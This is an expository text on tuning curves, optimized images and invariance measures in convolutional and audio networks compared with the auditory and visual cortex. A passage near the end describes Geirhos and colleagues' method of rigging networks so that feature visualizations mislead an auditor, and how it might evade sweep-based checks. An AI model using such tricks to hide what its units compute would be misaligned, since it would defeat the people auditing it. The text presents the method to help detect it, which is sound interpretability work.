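In *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019) measured both kinds of curve in a convolutional network with 13 layers of 128 units. They had trained it to recognize 18 kinds of animal and environmental sound from 0.19 seconds of raw waveform. It was correct 45.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

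The test sounds were 8-second samples of white noise modulated at different rates. Samples of white noise differ, so Koumura and colleagues averaged over 16 of them at each rate. Physiologists often use a tone at the neuron's preferred frequency as the carrier, but many units in this network had no single preferred frequency.

All the curves in the two lowest layers were flat. In layers 3 and 4, some units followed the modulation, but none had a measurable preference in its mean output. Such preferences first appeared in a few units in layer 5 and became common in the upper layers. Over the same layers, the modulation rates that units followed best became slower.

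A similar change takes place between the ear and the cortex. Koumura and colleagues collected published measurements from seven regions, ranging from the auditory nerve to the auditory cortex. They compared each region with each layer on four measures: the preferred rate and the upper cutoff rate, each calculated for following and for mean output. Lower layers were most similar to regions near the ear, and upper layers to regions near or in the cortex.

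The match between the lowest layers and the auditory nerve is partly due to the scoring. Three of the four measures had no published distribution for the auditory nerve. On each of these, Koumura and colleagues gave a layer a score of 1 if none of its units had a measurable value. A layer with no tuning therefore gets an average similarity of 0.75 to the auditory nerve, although auditory nerve fibres follow modulation even at high rates.

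The method may also have missed some tuning. The network's nonlinearity can produce values as low as −1, so Koumura and colleagues added 1 to every output before the analysis. Suppose a unit's output swings between 0 and 0.4 in step with the modulation. Its vector strength is 0.5, but adding 1 lowers it to 0.08. They counted any curve with a range below 0.1 as flat, so this unit would appear untuned. If outputs are smaller in the lower layers, some of the apparent increase in tuning could come from adding 1.

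Layers near the input will probably still show little tuning. White noise is positive as often as it is negative, so a weighted sum of its samples averages to zero however loud the noise is. The output can reflect loudness only after a nonlinearity that changes positive and negative values differently, and later layers then have to separate slow changes in loudness from fast ones.

Training was necessary for the resemblance to the auditory system. Before training, no unit was clearly selective for modulation rate. Across 100 points during training, the whole network's similarity to the auditory system had a rank correlation of 0.84 with its accuracy. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The comparison of 39 network designs is more convincing. Their accuracy ranged from 28.2% to 45.1%, and the more accurate ones tended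 to be more similar to the auditory system, with a correlation of 0.51. With a speech dataset instead, this correlation was only 0.33, although the layers matched the brain regions in the same order.

Koumura and colleagues also retrained the network with part of the original task removed. When they shuffled the category labels, very few units in the middle layers became tuned. When they shuffled the samples within each waveform, units in the middle layers followed much faster modulation than auditory neurons do. They also trained a network on natural sounds to copy the latest amplitude value instead of recognizing the sound. Few units in its upper layers had clear tuning in their mean output, and no layer resembled the regions in or near the cortex, so exposure to natural sounds was not enough to produce the tuning in the upper layers.

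Some features of the curves probably come from the network's design. In several layers, many units had peaks and dips at exactly the same modulation rates. Koumura and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect the cause is the convolutions, which combine samples at fixed intervals. If most units in a layer share a peak, it may be an artefact, and testing a network with different intervals would show whether the peak moves.

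For pure tones, they plotted the smallest amplitude that raised a unit's response above a threshold at each frequency. The preferred frequency appears as a trough, because the quietest sound is enough to pass the threshold there. Auditory neurons usually have one sharp trough, but units in the first three layers had many. Units around layer 5 had a few main troughs, and the curves in higher layers were more complicated. The difference is probably because animals have a cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency, while this network received the raw waveform. A network's tuning to modulation can apparently resemble the auditory system's even when its tuning to tones does not.

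### Telling pitch from frequency

A pure tone can't show whether a unit is tuned to frequency or to pitch, because the tone's frequency determines its pitch. Voices and most musical instruments produce many frequencies at once, called harmonics, which are multiples of a fundamental frequency. A note with a fundamental of 200 Hz, for example, also has harmonics at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. People still hear a pitch of 200 Hz if the 200 Hz component is missing.

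In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) used this to test units in networks trained to identify the fundamental frequency of speech and music in background noise. Each network's input was the simulated response of 100 auditory nerve fibres to a 50-millisecond sound, and its output was one of 700 narrow frequency classes. They trained 400 network designs and analysed the ten most accurate.

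A unit tuned to a frequency of 414 Hz should respond to a pure tone at 414 Hz and also to notes with fundamentals of 207, 138 and 103.5 Hz, because 414 Hz is a harmonic of each. Its tuning curve for notes will therefore have several peaks that depend on which harmonics the notes contain. A unit tuned to pitch should have the same curve whichever harmonics are present.

Saddler and colleagues played each of 2,304 fundamental frequencies between 80 and 640 Hz in five versions, 11,520 sounds in total. One version was a pure tone, and the others contained harmonics 1–9, 2–10, 4–12 or 6–14. They averaged each unit's output over time and calculated the correlation between its tuning curve for pure tones and each of its other four curves. They used the mean of these correlations to measure how strongly the unit was tuned to pitch.

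In the most accurate network, units in the first layer were tuned to frequency, those in the middle had complicated curves, and those in the last layer were clearly tuned to pitch. The mean correlation rose with depth in all ten networks. Saddler and colleagues then shifted the components of each note above the fundamental by up to half the fundamental frequency, so that they were no longer multiples of it. The spacing between components still grew with the nominal fundamental, but the tuning to pitch disappeared and the correlation no longer rose with depth. The units were therefore not simply responding to the spacing.

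The tuning in the last layer is unsurprising, because that layer has 700 units, one for each class the network learned to identify. But training did not guarantee that the tuning would carry over to artificial notes with no fundamental, or that it would develop gradually across the layers.

Correlation depends on the shapes of the curves, not their heights. The choice of harmonics did not change the preferred pitch of units in the last layer, but these units responded more strongly to notes with low-numbered harmonics. Fifty pitch-selective neurons recorded in marmosets show the same dependence on low-numbered harmonics, as do pitch-selective areas of the human brain.

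Averaging over time may also have hidden much of what the early layers contribute. Saddler and colleagues rescaled the simulated nerve fibres to have the same average firing rate, which removed any information about which fibres were most active. This had almost no effect on the networks' pitch judgments, so the networks must have relied largely on timing information, which nerve fibres carry by firing in step with sound waves. When the researchers retrained the networks with fibres that could follow waves only up to about 50 Hz, pitch discrimination became worse and less human-like. Timing seems to matter for other tasks too. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) found that precise timing made networks more human-like at locating sounds and understanding speech. Measuring vector strength in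 the early layers would show which units preserve this timing.

### Tones in newer audio models

Researchers have recently begun playing tones to much larger models, mostly to look for tonotopy, the arrangement in auditory cortex where neighbouring neurons prefer similar frequencies. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, sound and video. The researchers assigned its units positions on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond similarly. They played tones from 100 to 7,000 Hz and recorded which frequency gave each unit its largest mean response. To decide which units were tuned, they played several examples of each frequency and tested whether responses differed more between frequencies than between examples of the same frequency. Using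 several examples is one way to get a meaningful statistical test from a network without noise.

Neighbouring units tended to prefer similar frequencies, although the sheet had no single progression from low to high like the one in human auditory cortex. This similarity is weak evidence that tonotopy emerged from learning about sound, because the training rewarded similar responses in nearby units. AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe blurring the responses across the sheet before measuring preferences, to imitate a brain scan, and this blurring makes neighbours more alike. For speech and voices, they compared their model with a version trained without the spatial reward, and the same comparison for tones would be useful.

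In another model, tones produced good tuning curves but no map of preferred frequencies across the brain's surface. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain scans from video, sound and text. The experiment measured the model's predicted responses at points on the brain's surface, not units inside its audio network. The tones rose and fell through ten half-octave bands from 175 Hz to 5.6 kHz. A bell-shaped tuning curve fitted the response well at every point in the auditory areas, but the middle half of the preferred frequencies spanned only 0.14 octaves, or about 10% in frequency. Nearly all the points therefore shared one curve, which could not be detected from the quality of the individual fits.

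Strawa checked that the method could detect a map by running it on an artificial model with a known map, where the spread was 2 octaves. Loudness was another possible explanation for not finding a map, since people don't hear tones of equal amplitude as equally loud. Adjusting the tones for this did not produce a map either.

Researchers can also sort recordings by pitch instead of sweeping through frequencies. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied a 12-layer audio transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer, using notes from two collections of synthesizer sounds. They divided the notes into nine octaves and looked for neurons that were active for a large share of the notes in some octaves and few in others. In one collection, they found an average of 165 such neurons per octave. Some neurons were selective for the same octave in both collections, which makes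 it less likely that they were responding to the sound of a particular synthesizer.

The overlap was greatest for the lowest and highest octaves. Kawamura and colleagues take this as a sign that pitch height is a prominent property of sounds, but their method cannot distinguish a neuron that peaks in the top octave from one whose response keeps increasing with pitch, because it measures how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. Playing one synthesizer's notes in semitone steps, at equal loudness, would show the shape of each neuron's tuning curve.

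Other researchers test whether a layer contains information about pitch without measuring any unit's tuning. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) trains small networks to predict a speaker's pitch from the layers of two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, at different stages of training. Each small network has 256 hidden units, so it could compute pitch from a layer even if no single unit in that layer is tuned to pitch.

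## What a tuning curve confirms that an optimized image does not

The search for an optimized image usually starts from random noise and changes only the pixels, so the experimenter knows that those changes caused the rise in the unit's response. With photographs, the experimenter can't be sure which feature caused a response, because features tend to occur together. But an optimized image is only one point at which the unit responds strongly, and it doesn't show how the response falls as the image changes.

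Suppose two units have the same optimized image, a vertical edge. Both have a Gaussian tuning curve, exp(−θ²/2σ²), where θ is the angle from vertical, but σ is 10° for one and 40° for the other. Tilting the edge by 30° reduces the narrow unit's response to 1% of its maximum and the broad unit's to 75%. The narrow unit detects edges close to vertical, while the broad one gives at least half its maximum response to any edge within 47° of vertical.

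Width also determines how well a family of units covers a range. In a family of ten curve-detecting units with preferred orientations 36° apart, a curve halfway between two of those orientations would produce only 20% of the maximum response in the nearest units if σ were 10°, but 90% if σ were 40°. The ten optimized images would look like a complete set in either case.

A tuning curve also shows how the response falls off away from its peak. If the response stays flat over 40° and then drops sharply, the orientation in the optimized image is partly arbitrary, because the search could have stopped anywhere in that range. If the response drops below its usual level before recovering, some orientations suppress the unit.

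Sweeps can also test which parts of an optimized image matter. The image may contain a curve, two contrasting colours and a fine texture, and the unit's response may depend on all of them or only one. A plain black arc tests the curve alone. The Clarity team used this approach to show that simple drawings could strongly activate InceptionV1's curve detectors. However, a drawing can give a smooth tuning curve even if it produces only 5% of the response to the best photographs. In that case, the tuning curve describes a minor part of what the unit does.

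### Slices through a response landscape

A unit's response can be thought of as a landscape in which each possible image is a location and the response to it is the height there. An optimized image marks a peak, and a tuning curve shows how the height changes along one path.

Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, proposed a way to measure how a neuron's response changes around its optimal image without choosing a stimulus property beforehand. They give all images the same energy, as Berkes and Wiskott did, and search for the image x̂ that produces the largest response. With the energy set to 1, an image x is at distance δ from x̂ if the dot product of the two images equals cos δ. At distances of 18°, 36°, 54°, 72° and 90°, they search for the images that produce the highest and lowest responses. The highest-response images form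 an "invariance path", along which the response falls as slowly as possible, and the lowest-response images form a "selectivity path", along which it falls as fast as possible.

For a neuron that only computes a weighted sum, the response is the same along both paths, because every image at distance δ gives a response of cos δ. For the classical model of a complex cell, the responses differ. Along one path, shifting a grating's phase by a quarter of a cycle takes the image 90° from where it started, yet the response stays at its maximum. Along the selectivity path, the response falls as cos² δ, reaching half its maximum at 45° and zero at 90°. The tuning curve from any constant-energy sweep through x̂ must lie between these two response curves. A broad tuning curve may therefore mean that the unit is unselective, or that the experimenter varied a property that doesn't affect its response.

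Tsai and Cox treat the network as a black box and use no gradients, so that the method could also work on living neurons. They allow 100 evaluations per pixel to find the peak and 20 per pixel for each point on each path, so even a 1,000-pixel image could require 100,000 stimulus presentations for the peak alone. The search may also settle on a local peak instead of the highest one.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, applied the idea to monkeys by searching a smaller space. They used a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. Small changes to the numbers change the image smoothly. They used each neuron's firing rate to guide the search towards images that excited it, then measured its responses to images around the peak. Neurons from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to complex shapes and objects,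 had smooth, bell-shaped tuning. They suggest that such a neuron signals how far an image is from the neuron's preferred image.

Any smooth function falls away on both sides of a maximum, so the bell shape is not very surprising. The more informative result is that the bells extended across large changes to the image.

Suppose the landscape is a Gaussian hill, with response exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d from the peak. A straight sweep that passes 2σ from the peak gives a curve as wide as one through the peak but only 14% as high, so dividing each curve by its own maximum would make the two identical. Now suppose the unit also has a threshold, and its output is zero until the response passes 10% of its peak value. The sweep that misses the peak then gives a curve only about half as wide as the central one. Plain drawings are rarely a unit's best stimulus, so they may make the unit look more sharply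 tuned than it is.

Real tuning landscapes can have several peaks. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) examines level sets, each of which contains all the images that produce the same response, like a contour line on a map. For one inferotemporal neuron that preferred a red-pink round object, a contour at 80% of the maximum response ran through almost the whole range of hues while the object kept its shape.

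Wang and Ponce then ran 792,000 searches on 360 units from six layers of a ResNet-50, a photograph classifier that had been trained to resist images altered to fool it. For each response level, they searched outwards from a known peak and also from random starting points. The searches from random points found images farther from the peak in every layer, so Wang and Ponce concluded that the landscapes have separate peaks with no ridge of equal height between them. This conclusion depends on searches from the peak being able to reach every connected image, since searches that got stuck would give the same result.

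They also compared the distances from a single peak to the farthest and nearest images on the contour around it. In the layer just before the output, the farthest image was on average only 1.8 times as far away as the nearest, so the hills were nearly round. Hills in the middle layers were much more elongated, so the width of a curve through a middle-layer unit's peak can depend heavily on which property is varied. For a late unit, different sweeps through the same peak should give more similar widths, provided the experimenter measures the change in the image on a common scale.

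### When a bell looks like a ramp

If a sweep covers only one side of a response peak, the tuning curve is a ramp that keeps rising to the end of the range. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested whether this could explain why some studies report ramps and others report bell-shaped curves. They first used the responses of neurons in monkeys to guide a search through BigGAN, a model that generates realistic pictures of objects. They then changed the final image along 10 to 20 independent directions and measured the firing rate at several points on each.

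When the search reached a high firing rate, 178 of the 342 curves with significant tuning were bells (52%) and 41 were ramps (12%). When it did not, 26 of 103 were bells (25%) and 37 were ramps (36%). The peaks also clustered around the final image after successful searches and were scattered after unsuccessful ones. The same neuron could presumably produce either shape, depending on where the experimenter started.

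However, the neurons that were successfully excited were not a random sample, and neurons that are hard to excite may also have different or noisier tuning. In an artificial network, the experimenter can test this directly by taking slices through the same unit where its response is at its peak, about halfway down and near its lowest. If the curves change from ramp-shaped to bell-shaped as the slices approach the peak, the position of the slice explains the difference. For an ordinary sweep, the simplest precaution is to extend the range whenever the last stimulus produces the largest response.

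### Images that suppress a unit

Optimizing for the largest response does not show which images suppress a unit. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (*A Tale of Two Tails*, 2026) looked for such images in V4, a visual area between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex. They began with the distribution of each neuron's responses to natural images. If a neuron responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, the distribution has one long tail and a high skewness. A skewness near 2 is typical of one long tail, and a skewness near 0 means the distribution is roughly symmetrical.

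The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of a ResNet-50, and 4.43 for units in a late layer. Gondur and colleagues measured the units after the ReLU, which cuts off the lower tail, so part of the difference comes from the measurement. Measuring skewness before the ReLU would show how much of the difference remains.

To find out what suppressed the V4 neurons, researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, searched 500,000 photographs for those with the highest and lowest predictions, and showed these to the monkeys. The median response to the photographs with the lowest predictions, called "anti-preferred" images, was at about the 5th percentile of responses to random photographs. These images lowered firing below its level during a blank grey screen, so a lack of contrast can't explain the suppression.

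An orientation sweep makes suppression look more predictable than it is. In V1, the most suppressive orientation is often perpendicular to the preferred one, but in V4, a neuron's preferred images were almost no help in predicting its anti-preferred ones. Neurons with similar preferred images were usually suppressed by different images. A sweep can find a suppressive image only if the stimulus family contains it.

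An orientation sweep can miss the strongest suppression of even a simple cell. In simulations for *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the images that most suppressed a simple cell had its preferred orientation but a different phase. The tuning curve won't show this suppression if the experimenter uses only one phase or takes the root mean square over all phases.

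Knowing both extremes helps predict the responses in between. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks on different sets of images to predict the responses of their V4 models. With fewer than about 5,000 images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred photographs worked better than random photographs, while either kind alone worked worse. Images synthesized to maximize or minimize the response worked poorly. Gondur and colleagues suspect that the synthesized images were too unlike photographs and too similar to one another.

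The mixture also worked best for ResNet-50 units, even after the ReLU. For a unit that detects dogs, for instance, a predictor trained only on images containing dogs would learn small differences between breeds but never learn that cats and aeroplanes produce no response. A tuning curve measured only near its peak has the same weakness, so a sweep should continue until the response reaches its floor.

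### How well people predict responses from optimized images

If an optimized image explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels from InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two photographs would activate it more. With optimized images as references, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs that strongly activated the channel, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

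Optimized images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs they are meant to improve on. The task was also fairly easy, because the two photographs in each pair came from opposite ends of the response range. Participants only had to recognize a strong stimulus, not judge whether a tilted or faded version of it would give 80% or 20% of the maximum response. A sweep measures these intermediate responses directly.

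Part of the 82% may come from elimination. In the standard task, participants also see the images that activate the channel least, so they can reject a photograph that resembles those without knowing what the channel detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the most activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Because elimination raises accuracy by different amounts for different networks, it complicates comparisons such as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which used this kind of task to study nine networks.

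Elimination probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over optimized images. Borowski and colleagues also tested participants with a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, and accuracy was 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph.

A later experiment tested the main argument for optimized images, that they isolate the cause of a response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked participants which would activate a unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye should expect a square over the eye to lower its activation more than one over the tail. Accuracy was 68% with optimized images as references, 66–67% with other kinds of reference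 and 60% with none. Optimized images therefore helped a little, about as much as photographs did.

A sweep would have given the right answer every time in this task, because Zimmermann and colleagues used one to determine the correct answers. They moved the square across each photograph, recorded the unit's response at every position, and used the positions with the highest and lowest responses. But each sweep applies only to one photograph, whereas participants were trying to use a general idea of what the unit detects.

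People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a unit. Colin and colleagues took features from six networks, showed participants an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each one, and asked them to describe the feature and rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six in a separate task, where participants had to click on the part of a new image that would activate the feature.

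### When the optimized image is wrong

The result of an optimization depends partly on the method. Without constraints, the images tend to look like noise, so researchers add rules that favour smoother or more natural ones. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), hand-designed rules can introduce biases of their own. In their 2026 experiments, for example, Wang and Ponce let the same neuron guide two searches at once, one with BigGAN and one with a model that produces textures. For one inferotemporal site, the texture model ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images produced similar firing rates. Both contained a curved edge. Presenting that edge alone and varying its curvature would show whether the edge was enough to produce the response.

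The optimized image with the largest response may not be the one that most clearly shows what a neuron is selective for. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes using a model that predicts brain scans to search repeatedly for images that would excite a face-selective area of the brain. The images generally looked like faces, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response.

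Newer methods can produce images that people find easier to understand, but a recognizable image can still misrepresent what the neuron responds to. *VITAL* (2025) had 58 participants judge how well images matched a word or a set of photographs that activated the same neuron, and images from its method scored higher than those from older ones.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by building networks whose optimized images are misleading. In one, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimized image shows a donut. The unit is part of a circuit with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that appear during optimization. The circuit passes on the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a donut unit for anything else. Applying this method to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer reduced the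 network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A sweep made by altering photographs should expose the trick, since the unit would respond to feathers but not to donuts. Drawings are riskier because they are synthetic too. If the classifier classified them as optimized images, a series of drawn rings would give a smooth tuning curve and seem to confirm that the unit detects donuts. Geirhos and colleagues report that their changes didn't affect the network's behaviour on unusual inputs, which makes this less likely. But someone trying to deceive an auditor could train the classifier on drawings as well.

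Their other trick needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component that stays at zero within the range of activations photographs produce and dominates the response above it. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same optimized image, although the network's accuracy didn't change. An ordinary sweep would show that the units differ, as long as no drawing pushed a unit beyond its natural range. Recording each unit's strongest response to photographs beforehand would show when a drawing exceeds that range.

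The networks that most researchers study probably haven't been sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They used images optimized for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. For each earlier layer, they measured how closely the activity caused by an optimized image of a cat, for example, resembled the activity caused by photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. For roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the optimized images scored close to 0. The optimized cat images activated the cat unit, but mostly without the intermediate activity that photographs of cats produce.

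A tuning curve alone would not reveal this problem, because it records only the final response, and drawings could also activate the unit through an unusual route. The experimenter can apply the same check to drawings by comparing the activity they cause in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs that strongly activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units, so their result may not apply to units near the input, such as curve detectors, which have fewer layers before them in which the routes can diverge.

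Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extreme responses can predict its other responses. Suppose we know the images that give a unit its highest and lowest responses, along with both values. If we guess the midpoint for every other image, we are never wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error if the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, because for any rule, there is a unit with the same two extreme images on which the rule's error is at least that large.

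This result is about the worst case. Real units are evidently more predictable, since Borowski's participants scored 82%. Tuning curves have a similar limit, because 36 measurements don't determine the response to any other image unless we assume something about the unit. But a sweep needs only a modest assumption. If the response changes by at most 4% of its maximum per degree, measurements 5° apart fix every response between them to within 10% of the maximum, because no orientation is more than 2.5° from a measured one. The streaks in the curve detectors' heat maps show that a unit can violate such an assumption. Finer steps can test it along a sweep, but covering all possible images this densely would be impossible.

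Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore rather than confirm. An optimized image can suggest which property to vary, and sweeping that property can then show whether the unit responds to it as expected.

### A perfect curve with something missing

A sweep can also miss what an optimized image would have revealed, as with the edge neuron that green fur also activated. If a unit responds equally to vertical edges and a honeycomb texture, a sweep of edges can still produce a perfect bell-shaped curve that has a high selectivity index and passes the shuffle test. The results would be the same if the unit didn't respond to honeycomb at all.

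Separate peaks like these may be common in late layers, judging by Wang and Ponce's searches of ResNet-50. In the brain, they found neurons that responded to images with no obvious connection, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They think such images often share a small local feature, in which case the neuron has only one preference. For the inferotemporal site with two optimized images, that feature could be the curved edge.

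Their evidence for shared features is statistically clear, but the effect is small. They mapped which parts of the optimized images best predicted each neuron's response. When the same neuron had guided both searches, the median correlation between its two maps was 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different neurons. With a correlation this low, neurons could still have more than one preference.

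For the honeycomb unit, repeating the optimization from many random starting points would probably find both peaks. Photographs that strongly activate the unit should also include some honeycombs. Measuring the edges in finer steps would only make the same bell-shaped curve smoother.

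## Testing a claim that a unit is invariant

"Invariant to size" can mean that a unit's response to each shape stays constant as the shape grows, or only that the shapes keep the same order, from strongest response to weakest, while the responses themselves rise or fall. A flat tuning curve suggests that a unit is invariant to the property on the horizontal axis, but a unit that never distinguished between shapes can also have a flat curve. The table gives invented responses for three units, each tested with three shapes at two sizes.

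| Unit | Size | Circle | Square | Star | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 |
| A | large | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| B | small | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 |
| B | large | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 |
| C | small | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | large | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unit A responds 60% less to every shape when the shape is large, but it still prefers the circle to the square and the square to the star, so its preference is invariant to size even though its response is not. Unit B switches its preference from the circle to the square, yet its mean response is the same at both sizes. If we plot the mean response over shapes against size, A's curve falls steeply and B's is flat. Unit C's curve is also flat, although C doesn't detect any shape. Someone using this plot to find a size-invariant shape detector would therefore pick B or C instead of A.

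Averaging over sizes instead is just as misleading. B's means are then 7.5 for the circle, 7.5 for the square and 1 for the star, so B appears not to distinguish circles from squares.

The correlation between a unit's small-size and large-size responses is 1 for A, 0.39 for B, and undefined for C, whose responses don't vary. Multiplying all the responses at one size by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it measures whether the pattern of preference is preserved but not whether the responses become stronger or weaker. A full report needs both the correlation and the change in strength.

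Varying one property at a time can also miss that B's preferred shape changes with size. Suppose an experimenter shows B a small circle, square and star, which give responses of 10, 5 and 1, and then enlarges only the circle, which lowers the response from 10 to 5. If size simply scaled every response, the large square would give 2.5 and the large star 0.5. They actually give 10 and 1, but the experimenter never showed those images. Testing invariance therefore requires varying the properties jointly, and the claim should state the range tested, for example "prefers circles to squares at widths of 20 to 60 pixels, on a grey background".

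### Early scores for invariance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score designed to exclude units like C. They count a unit as firing when its output passes a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires for 1% of random inputs. They then take inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform them, and find the proportion of transformed versions for which the unit still fires. The score is

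S = L / G

where L is that proportion and G is the proportion of random inputs for which the unit fires. A unit that always fires scores 1. A unit that fires for every transformed input but only 1% of random ones scores 100.

In one test, Goodfellow and colleagues used only gratings as inputs. They changed the phase or the orientation from its best value and held everything else at its best. Their random gratings had four frequencies, about 20 orientations and about 20 phases, which gives roughly 1,600 combinations. A unit that fires at every phase of one orientation and frequency already fires for about 1% of these. A unit that responded equally to every phase and every orientation of one frequency would fire for a quarter of them, and no threshold could bring it closer to 1%. Its score would be only 4, so the score favours units with a single invariance over units with several.

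They also used natural videos, filmed at 60 frames per second, and checked whether a unit that fired for a patch in one frame also fired for the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In a network with convolution and pooling, the second layer scored higher than the first on every test. From the first layer to the second, the score rose from 68.7 to 95.3 for the phase of gratings and from 52.3 to 77.8 for their orientation, but only from 15.2 to 23.0 for videos of sideways movement and from 10.7 to 19.3 for videos of objects turning in depth. Autoencoders without convolution improved much less with depth. The grating and video scores are not strictly comparable, because the thresholds came from different random inputs. Still, a unit with a nearly perfect score for shifted gratings may tolerate much less movement in a real scene.

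A better-known test followed in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then searched for units that responded to faces, human bodies or cats. The best face unit separated faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best cat unit reached about 75%.

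To test the face unit for invariance, Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces and used ten sequences of heads turning in depth. They plotted the mean response over the ten faces and concluded that the unit was robust to all three changes. But they did not transform the images of other objects in the same way. If enlarging any image raised the unit's response, the curve for faces would look robust even if the unit could no longer distinguish faces from other objects. Recomputing the accuracy at each size, with faces and other objects rescaled alike, would show whether this happened. Le and colleagues report no invariance curves for the cat unit, although they conclude that the face, body and cat detectors are all invariant to scale and rotation.

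### Shapes from monkey experiments in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested preference directly by showing AlexNet 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. Physiologists had used the same set to study monkey V4, where many neurons respond to a particular kind of bend at a particular place on an object's outline. The shapes were white on black and at most 32 pixels wide, in images 227 pixels wide.

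The angular position and curvature model describes this kind of tuning. It predicts the response to shape i as

R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where j runs over points on the outline. The curvature c goes from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp point, and a is the direction of the point from the centre of the shape. The unit prefers curvature μ_c at position μ_a, the two σ values set the widths of its tuning, and k scales the result. Only the best-matching point on the outline counts.

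Conv2-113, a unit in AlexNet's second layer, fits the model well, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual responses. It prefers a sharp point at the upper left, and its tuning for the point's angular position has a standard deviation, σ_a, of 23°. Rotating a shape with a point there by 45° reduces the predicted response to 15% of its peak, unless the rotation brings another point into the same position.

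Pospisil and colleagues examined 22,096 units. In the convolutional layers they used only the unit at the central position of each channel, since the others have the same weights. They excluded units that responded to too few shapes to compare with V4. From the second layer onwards, the median correlation with the model was slightly higher than the median of 0.48 for 109 V4 neurons. But real neurons are noisy, and after correcting for this they found a higher median in V4 than in any layer. Training mattered, because in a copy of AlexNet with random weights only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5.

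So far, every shape had been in the centre of the receptive field. To find out whether the preference survived elsewhere, the researchers moved the whole set sideways in two-pixel steps and recorded the responses to every shape at every position. Their measure of translation invariance is

TI = Σ Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ SD(p_i) SD(p_j)

where p_i is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. It is an average of the correlations between positions in which positions with weak, nearly uniform responses count for less. Suppose the response is a position profile multiplied by a shape preference, so that p_i = g_i h, with every g_i positive. Each covariance is then g_i g_j Var(h), which is also the product of the two standard deviations, and TI is 1. If we treat the two sizes in the table as two positions, unit A scores 1 and unit B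 scores 0.39.

Conv2-113 resembled unit B. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its responses were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre. A plot of response strength against position would have made it look tolerant of the shift. The photographs that activated it most contained lines at one orientation, so it was probably responding to any suitable edge in the right place, and moving a shape by 13 pixels puts a different part of the outline there.

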